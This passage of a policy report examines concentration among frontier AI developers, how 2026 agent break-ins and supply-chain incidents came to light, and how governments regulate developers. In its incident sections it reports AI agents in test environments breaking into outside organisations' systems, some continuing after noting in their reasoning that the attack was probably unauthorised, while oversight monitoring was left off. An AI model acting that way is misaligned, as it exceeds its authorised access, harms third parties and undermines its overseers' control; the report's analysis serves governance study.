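The main lesson about concentration is that it makes more victims depend on one firm's disclosure. A victim that notices nothing has to rely on whoever ran the agent to come forward, however many developers there are. One review at OpenAI can search the records of an enormous number of agents, while forty small developers would need forty reviews, and some would lack the money or the will to do them. But if the large firm waits a month to disclose, everyone its agents have affected waits too. The firm also has some control over how the news comes out. The tabled messages show that government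 staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

Services Australia had to repair its own portal. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. The Straits Times reported that the company also promised money for the country's cyber defences and a local response team. In October its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry that it had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). If the measures work, they will protect any website from OpenAI's agents, but not from other developers' agents.

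### Three organisations that noticed nothing

The Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test transcripts, and the company found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to The Deep View, a technology newsletter. None of the three had noticed. The earliest case dated from April, and Anthropic announced its findings on 30 July.

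All of the break-ins came from machines run by Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic. According to the law firm Lowenstein, the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. The models therefore attacked real companies. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on.

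Responsibility is also more spread out. Anthropic chose the partner and wrote or approved tests with few limits, but the faulty configuration was in Irregular's environment. A regulator that inspected only Anthropic's own systems would have missed the network fault, because the tests ran on separate infrastructure.

Concentration may have helped bring these cases to light. With only a few frontier developers, each can easily follow what happens to the others, and Anthropic had a reason to check its own tests once a close competitor admitted to a serious failure in similar ones. A small developer in a crowded market might have assumed its own tests were unaffected. But this is a guess from one example, and Anthropic might have done the review anyway.

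### Business software and a code library

Attackers can also get into frontier developers' systems through the ordinary office software these companies buy. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, describes how agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, entered Anthropic's business systems through other companies' products. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article.

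Both companies accept that the agents got into Anthropic's systems, but they disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of information from its IT, sales and personnel systems, including some customers' contact and account details. It said that model weights, source code and conversations with Claude were safe, that its monitoring had picked up part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. Anthropic believes Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and broke the rules for outsiders who look for flaws in its systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

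Cathedral sells security, so it benefits if the finding looks serious, whereas Anthropic has an interest in playing it down. The most reliable facts are therefore the ones both accept. They show that a small outside team could access a leading developer's office systems for at least part of a day, but not that its models were at risk. The team could not reach the weights, which suggests that Anthropic keeps them well apart from its sales software.

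Concentration among model developers contributed almost nothing to this incident. Alex Stamos, security chief of the coding start-up Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone. A developer with 1 percent of the market would buy similar software and could have the same weakness. Anthropic's size matters mainly because it makes the company a more valuable target. If the vendors repaired the flaws, their other customers also benefited, whether or not they use AI.

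Many AI applications use LiteLLM, a free code library maintained by a small start-up. It lets a program send requests to models from more than 100 providers in the same format, and companies often use it to avoid depending on one model developer. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions on PyPI, the main public repository for Python code. These versions collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them.

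An engineer at FutureSearch, a small AI company, noticed the malicious code because a mistake in it made his computer run out of memory. He published a warning, and PyPI blocked the two altered versions within a few hours of their release. People and automated systems had already downloaded them tens of thousands of times. Mercor, a start-up that recruits specialists to help train AI models, later confirmed that it was among the companies affected. Without the attackers' mistake, the altered versions might have stayed available for much longer.

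PyPI could withdraw the altered versions for everybody at once, much as Microsoft repaired EchoLeak for every Copilot customer. But that didn't recover the stolen keys, so each organisation that had installed an altered version had to work out which keys were on the computer and replace them. Some of those organisations didn't know they used LiteLLM, because another program had installed it.

An index of model suppliers would not have shown this risk. Suppose the law firm uses LiteLLM to switch between three developers. An outage at one of them matters less, but the keys for all three are stored together, and one bad version of the library can expose them all. A firm that used a single developer directly would have been unaffected in March. Using several suppliers can therefore make a firm dependent on the software that switches between them. The rest of the industry can also come to depend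 on a start-up that few regulators would think to supervise.

### Outages at shared suppliers

A failure can spread just as far without an attacker. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted websites, banks and AI services for about 15 hours. Downdetector, which collects complaints about outages, received more than 17 million reports covering over 3,500 companies. The number of complaints is a poor measure of loss, because thousands of people may report a game outage while a hospital reports nothing. The number of companies is more useful because it gives some idea of how many services relied on one supplier.

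A shorter outage a month later showed more clearly that competing language-model platforms can rely on the same supplier. Cloudflare carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites and filters out attacks on them. On 18 November, an oversized internal file caused its network to return errors, and many people could not open ChatGPT or Claude. Cloudflare restored most traffic in about three hours and all of it in less than six. It published a detailed explanation the same day.

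A law firm that paid for both assistants so it would have a backup could have lost access to both at once. If each assistant is unavailable for 15 hours a year and their failures are independent, both will be down together for an average of about a minute and a half a year (15² ÷ 8,760 hours). A single three-hour fault at a network company they share would make their joint downtime that year more than 100 times as long.

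In both outages, concentration increased the scale of the harm but also allowed a central repair. The concentration was among cloud and network companies, so having twenty frontier developers would not have helped if most of them had used the same two suppliers.

### Which incidents get into the record

Four of the organisations that agents broke into, the three in Anthropic's review and Services Australia, did not notice at the time. The public knows about these break-ins because a developer searched its own records and reported them. A developer that never searched, or that searched and did not report what it found, would appear to have a better security record than OpenAI or Anthropic.

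METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst. The public AI Incident Database relies on published reports, so it omits incidents that no journalist or company has written about. Its entry on the Medicare breach draws on only a handful of reports.

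Large firms also attract more attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large developer has 100 incidents a year and that journalists, researchers and its own staff make 20 of them public. Forty small developers have five incidents each, or 200 in total, but only four of those become public. The public record would show five times as many incidents at the large developer as at all the small ones together, although it actually had half as many.

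Disclosure dates can also make incidents seem more clustered than they were. Most of the agent break-ins that became public between July and September 2026 had happened earlier, some in April. A graph by disclosure date would show a sudden rise that summer, partly because companies checked old records after the Hugging Face case.

There is no fragmented market of frontier developers, so there is no comparable record from one. Incidents involving open-weight models can't substitute for that record, because the people who run these models may keep no logs and have little reason to report anything. Hugging Face initially couldn't tell whether its attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one. If the attacker had used an open-weight model, the case might still be unsolved, and it would provide very little evidence of how the model's developer behaved.

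Even the results from the two developers that searched their records can't be compared. Anthropic found three affected organisations in about 141,000 test transcripts, and OpenAI searched billions of training and test runs. A transcript and a run may be different units, the agents had different tasks and freedoms, and each company decided what to count as an incident. A useful incident rate would require a shared definition of an incident and a common measure of activity, such as hours of agent work with internet access.

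## How governments have regulated a small number of developers

Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, which could eventually produce some of the comparable records that outsiders lack. Other governments have taken advantage of the small number of developers in different ways. The European Union sets detailed duties backed by large fines, the White House negotiates over individual releases, and financial regulators supervise the suppliers that banks depend on.

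### California's disclosure law

The California law, SB 53, applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall only on companies that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, a risk is catastrophic if it could lead to more than fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework must also describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models and how it would respond to an incident.

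Some information goes only to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that large developers must send in, normally every three months, their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Internal use can harm other companies, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's internal tests.

SB 53 doesn't contain a security standard. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But the law does make the promises in a company's own framework enforceable. If a framework requires two employees to approve every copy of a model's weights and one employee makes a copy alone, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company without that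 rule wouldn't violate its framework by allowing the same thing, so companies have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The maximum penalty is also small, at 0.01 percent of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but many of the incidents of 2026 may not qualify. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft. The state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California. OpenAI contacted the Australian agency 29 days after documenting the breach, almost twice the time California allows for reportable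 incidents.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. A government that regulates AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce the evidence governments lack. It lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the results and allows public bodies to check their claims.

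Checking was still the weaker part of California's approach when Ziosi's report came out in November 2026. Ziosi concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Ziosi also considers some basic questions unsettled, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. California's first yearly summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how many reports the law has produced. The clearest result so far is that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

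New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's July 2026 law as the strongest US framework of its kind at that time.

The careers of the Carnegie report's contributors also show that the state and the companies it oversees are recruiting from the same small group of specialists. One of the report's writers now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another works for Anthropic. Ball advised the project and has since joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper.

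### Europe's duties and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, pose a systemic risk. It places its strictest duties on the developers of these models, who must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and the machines they run on. Developers of all general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

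A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Meta still has the same legal duties under the Act as Google, but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

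The code is more specific about security than SB 53. A signatory has to say which kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, including criminals and disloyal employees. It has to encrypt the model's weights, keep track of every device that holds a copy, and get outsiders to review its security. An inspector could check most of these measures without relying on the company to interpret them, which makes this part of the code close to a real security standard.

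The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exception makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But Raschka estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026. A closed model could therefore stop being covered within a few months of its release, while customers were still sending it confidential documents.

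The code and SB 53 also focus on stolen weights and catastrophes. A developer could follow every security measure in the code and still let customers install a calendar connector with access to their whole mailbox.

Europe's deadlines for reporting incidents are stricter. Under the code, a signatory has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model has caused serious disruption to critical infrastructure. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fit these categories more easily than California's. It is less clear how the duties apply to a model that a developer has never offered to the public in Europe.

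Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission has had this power for only four months, a short time for a contested investigation, so it is too early to tell whether the fines change what developers do.

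The EU also gave developers until August 2027 to make models already on sale before August 2025 comply with the Act. Two years is a normal grace period for machinery or medical equipment, but most language models are on sale for less time than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, for example, will both be withdrawn before the deadline.

### How the White House came to control releases

The Trump administration at first opposed rules like these. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the administration tried to remove regulation that it saw as an obstacle to beating China. It changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

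| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By early May | White House officials brief executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans to vet new models |
| 2 June | The president signs an order on voluntary government testing |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the public loses access |
| 26 June | At the government's request, OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners |
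| 8 July | Axios reports that OpenAI has the government's approval for a wide release |
| 4 August | Leading companies agree to a testing framework at the White House |
| September | Six companies sign an accord on safety controls and audits |
| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for that accord |

The small number of developers made this approach possible, since officials would have had trouble explaining their early plans to forty companies. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that they explained them to just three.

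Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Thirty days is about half of the nine weeks between OpenAI's flagship releases, so even a voluntary review can last for much of the time that a model is the company's newest.

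The order states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence for new models. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used its separate export powers to force Anthropic's two models off the market. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that this made the testing programme voluntary in name only, because every other developer had seen what could happen. The centre often opposes the administration but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, also calls the system a de facto licensing regime.

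OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was limiting its launch at the government's request. In a memo to employees, quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), he wrote that this wasn't the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The White House, however, said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate if officials said what they wanted and OpenAI chose not to find out what would happen if it refused.

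### Strong control without a published standard

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a power counts as real only if somebody has used or rehearsed it. By that standard, the US government has more control over frontier developers than California or the European Union does. Within two weeks in June, it changed who could use the newest models from two of the three leading developers.

But outsiders can't check a model against requirements they haven't seen. The framework from August was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. A source familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", according to Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook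 private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, likewise says that the administration regularly holds back releases on unspecified criteria.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions in such a framework secret. A published list of hacking tests would help criminals see what the models can do, and developers could train their models to look harmless on those tests. But these reasons don't explain why the public can't know which developers must submit a model, what kind of result delays a release or how a company can appeal.

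Secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who holds back one company's model while letting a competitor release a similar one. With only three or four developers, a delay of a few weeks could change which company leads the market. If the criteria were public, the delayed company could at least point to a rival that had passed with the same results.

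The framework may still improve security. While the government reviews a model, the developer is reportedly supposed to keep it in a highly secure environment, log access in detail and limit its own employees' use. But companies were told to submit models that are almost ready to launch, so these precautions would not cover earlier internal tests.

The September accord is more public, although it is also voluntary. SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed with the administration's AI task force, which is called the Super Intelligence Force:

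| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create a staff team that watches for safety problems in its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and dates for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying |

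The auditors are due a month before the standards. An auditor who starts on 1 January may have nothing to check the company against until February, and the standards will then be the company's own. There is no deadline for finishing the audits. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement Anderson found unreliable in the older market for security certificates.

Government testers could provide an independent check on both the companies and the White House, but their independence is now in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, which is supposed to be an independent division of the department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A technical finding is less useful to outsiders if they can't tell whether a political office influenced it.

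### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would replace this informal system with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require testing and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
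| Who tests the models | Government staff working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Power over releases | The commerce secretary can block a model | Every advanced model needs approval first | The government can block a dangerous model |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Set through licensing | No |

The MONITOR Act is closest to what the White House already does, except that the licence would have a basis in law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves developers the most freedom. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the July version, but he isn't formally a sponsor of Lori Trahan's revised version.

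The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models become more capable and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would be enough to ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people or companies. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could have sought compensation from OpenAI instead of relying on its goodwill. Celeste Maloy, the act's Republican sponsor, describes it more modestly as clear rules for companies and an outside check on their work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

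Government testing is practical mainly because there are so few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with roughly five developers, public testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers. If all five released flagship models as often as OpenAI does and each review took 30 days, the government would conduct 29 reviews a year, with two or three under way at any time. Forty developers releasing at the same pace would require 231 reviews a year, with 19 under way at once. The institute also warns that a testing requirement has force only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

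Private testers could add capacity later. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government do all the testing at first. Once enough qualified private organisations exist, each developer would choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign a second, so a developer that picked a lenient tester would still face one it hadn't picked. The government would keep doing some tests itself so that it could recognise poor work by private testers.

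The same proposal would let a senior official halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, where it would need substantial evidence of severe harm. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised California's law for having no emergency power.

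Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release eight more flagship models in that time.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has also used its power as a customer against a single developer. Early in 2026 Anthropic asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted.

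The Pentagon could threaten and punish Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to take its place, which supports the argument in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government needs more than one capable supplier to have leverage. But the threat also hurt the government, because OpenAI wasn't a full substitute for Anthropic. By early May, Axios reported, the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models.

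In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the main designation, two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

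That argument could apply to every hosted model. A developer that can fix a flaw for all its customers at once can also change how the model behaves for all of them. Under the maturity view, this central control is an advantage, but a military customer may see it as a reason not to depend on the product.

The dispute was about which uses Anthropic would allow, so the designation is not much evidence of how well the company protects its systems. It also put at risk users who had no part in the dispute. A defence contractor that had built its software around Claude had to consider replacing the model, however secure it was. The export controls in June had a similar effect on ordinary customers. Anthropic normally gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but a law firm that had built its assistant on Fable 5 could not count on any notice from the government.

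### Suppliers that banks depend on

Financial regulators supervise some suppliers, whatever technology they sell, because banks depend on them and can't easily replace them. The failure of one cloud company could stop a hundred banks from processing payments, even if each bank had chosen the company carefully.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. Every bank and insurer must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, and European regulators use these registers to work out which suppliers are critical. They consider how many institutions use a company, how important its services are, and how hard it would be to switch. Similar registers for language models would help regulators count how many important organisations rely on each developer, which market surveys can't show. They would be less useful for a free library like LiteLLM, because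 a bank can install it without signing a contract.

The first list came out on 18 November 2025 and named 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google. It did not include any company that mainly develops language models, or Cloudflare, whose network failed the same day.

This regime still reaches some models through the cloud companies that host them. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud has a contract with a designated company, and regulators can inspect how Amazon keeps the service running. Regulators have much less say over how Anthropic trains the model or how well it resists prompt injection. If the bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic, only the bank's own duties apply. These include having a plan for leaving an important supplier, which would have helped customers of Fable 5 in June.

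The regulators have limited powers over a designated company. They can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. A company that refuses to cooperate with an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily turnover, for at most six months. The maximum total is about half a percent of annual turnover, compared with 3 percent under the AI Act. If a company ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using its services. When hundreds of banks rely on the company, this threat is as hard to carry out as a shutdown order against a dominant developer.

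Britain's regime gives the Bank of England and the financial regulators similar powers, but only over companies the Treasury has designated. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury hadn't designated any companies, and a committee of MPs urged it to designate major AI and cloud companies.

### Which developers the rules miss

Most of the laws and proposals define their targets by the amount of computing power used for training, sometimes combined with money:

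| Rule | Calculations used in training | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU, strictest duties | More than 10²⁵ | No minimum |
| SB 53, basic duties | More than 10²⁶ | No minimum |
| SB 53, most duties | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation | At least 10²⁶ | At least $100 million a year on training |

These thresholds work well for the leaders, but can miss an efficient follower. The cheap model that DeepSeek trained in late 2024 had 37 billion parameters active at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token:

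6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, although Goldstein and Salib describe the model as better than GPT-4.

A fixed threshold also covers less over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of quality halves every eight months, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today while staying below California's threshold almost immediately, and below Europe's after about 27 months. This is reasonable if a law is meant to cover only the newest dangers. But if a model that can design an attack on a power grid is dangerous today, a model with the same ability that takes less computing power will be dangerous in two years. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a measure of what models can do.

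Open-weight models are harder to regulate, even when they exceed a threshold, because copies cannot be recalled after release. The EU exempts these models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk, while SB 53 has no general exemption for them. Both laws can require the original developer to test a model before release.

The White House framework appears to exclude open-weight models. Nolan reports that people in the industry disagree about who benefits. The exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, since they avoid a 30-day review. It could also hurt them if customers come to prefer models with what looks like government approval. The framework doesn't cover the Chinese open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most.

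Governments can regulate foreign developers that want customers in their markets. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, including OpenAI and Google. The EU has much less power over a Chinese developer that puts a free model online and earns nothing in Europe. A government can still restrict use of the model, as the two US House committee chairs proposed when they recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work.

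Australia has to rely on access to its market to regulate the leading developers, because they are all foreign. In November it announced six duties for frontier developers that want to operate there, covering security controls, serious risks, independent evaluation, incident reports, published frameworks and compliance with updated standards. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that a new regulator could impose significant penalties, but that the government hasn't set their size or a date for the law. A developer could threaten to leave Australia more easily than the EU, because Australia's market is smaller. Developers would have little reason to leave if Australia copied duties they already meet in Europe.

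The rules for developers mostly don't apply to companies that build on other companies' models. In Europe, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary adjustments use far less. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for applications in sensitive areas such as hiring, but a calendar connector for a law firm would rarely fall under them.

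| Approach | Open-weight models | Foreign developers | Companies that build on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered above the threshold | Hard to penalise without business in California | Mostly not covered |
| EU duties | Covered, with some exemptions | Covered if they offer a model in the EU | Covered only after very large modifications |
| White House framework | Apparently left out | US developers in practice | Not covered |
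| Financial regulators | Only through a company that hosts them | Covered if critical to local banks | Covered if critical to local banks |

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act could reach some of these companies indirectly. If a developer had to pay whenever its model was tricked into damaging someone else's systems, it would have a financial reason to refuse connectors that request too much access. The government could then regulate five developers and leave them to police thousands of smaller suppliers, as browser makers police certificate authorities. The rule would need careful wording, because a developer might avoid paying by blaming the connector, or use the risk of liability as an excuse to block connectors that compete with its own.

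## Whether the leading developers have adopted common security standards

California enforces each company's own framework, and the companies that signed the White House accord will write their own minimum standards. Whether the developers have a common security standard therefore depends largely on what they have promised and how closely their promises match.

The leading developers share some general rules. Their products connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a de facto standard, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have auditors check their business products under SOC 2, a scheme from the American accounting profession. These auditors check matters such as who can open customers' data, but each company describes its own controls, which need not cover prompt injection or an agent that escapes its test environment. The companies make their promises about the dangers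 of frontier models mostly in their safety frameworks.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work or have worked for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

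These marks are low, but the benchmark is demanding. AI companies have had a few years to develop their practices, while nuclear power and aviation had decades. The benchmark is also partly SaferAI's work, since one of the scorers, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the ideal framework behind the criteria.

Whether companies share a common standard depends more on how much their scores differ than on how high the scores are. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into what they call the peer ceiling. A company that matched the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

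| Part of the framework | Best existing promises combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Measures to reduce risk | 54% | 21% |
| Finding risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest for decision-making and checks, which require no scientific advances. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75 percent.

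Even equal scores wouldn't prove that companies follow the same standard. If one company met the first five of ten equally weighted criteria and another met the last five, both would score 50 percent with no promises in common.

Scores vary especially widely on security thresholds, which are promises about how well a company will protect a model once the model reaches some level of capability. For example, a company might promise to keep a model's weights safe from organised criminals once the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, scored 90 percent, Google DeepMind scored 75 percent, and OpenAI scored 10 percent. Most companies scored below 50 percent.

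In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scale that all the leading developers could use. It defines five levels of security for model weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Google DeepMind's framework refers to these levels. If every developer did the same, outsiders could compare their promises directly, though someone would still have to check that the companies kept them.

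Many of the promises are currently too vague to check. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in promises about decisions as important as pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

Some companies also judge their risks relative to what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause makes a company's standard depend on its most careless rival. Consolidation would make these promises more stable, though no stricter, because fewer rivals could trigger the clause. If each rival independently had a 10 percent chance of such a release in a given year, the chance of at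 least one would be 27 percent with three rivals and 65 percent with ten.

### A good framework is not good security

G42's high score shows why written commitments should not be taken as proof of strong security. It is easy for a company to promise to protect a very dangerous model before it has one, and G42 isn't among the leading suppliers in any of the market estimates. OpenAI may protect its weights better than G42 does while publishing less about how. It has some reason to publish less, because a detailed description of its defences would help attackers.

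Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored only whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Some of the scoring also involved judgement.

The incidents of 2026 show that a security framework can require monitoring and isolation without anyone noticing that a machine has neither. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but hadn't switched it on during the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic had the best framework of the twelve, but its models still broke into three organisations because a testing partner had left machines connected to the internet.

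A low score is more informative than a high one. It shows that outsiders have little to hold the company to, though not that the company is insecure. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for companies' own planning than for holding them to account.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The twelve frameworks date from one point in time, and companies keep revising them. Stelling and colleagues had already found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific, often without an explanation. Unless a company lists its changes and the reasons for them, readers can't easily tell whether it has learned something or just given itself more leeway.

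In the most important revision of 2026, Anthropic gave itself more flexibility. In February it dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if one company stops alone, less careful competitors may take the lead. That is a reasonable argument for a common standard, but it also means the company with the best score had decided that some of its earlier promises made sense only if others made them too.

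Other changes pushed towards uniformity. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the signatories of the European code of practice have accepted the same list of security measures. It is unclear which effect was larger. Finding out would require scoring the new versions against the same 65 criteria and checking which criteria the companies meet in common.

Government testers still regard much of this work as unfinished. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in October 2026, sets out practices that the institute thinks developers urgently need, especially for risks that arise during development. The institute hopes to work with companies to establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements.

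### From a forum to a standards authority

The leading developers have tried to coordinate since 2023, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes safety guidance and helps its members exchange information about threats. It can't fine a member or stop a release, so a company that ignores its advice risks only minor damage to its reputation.

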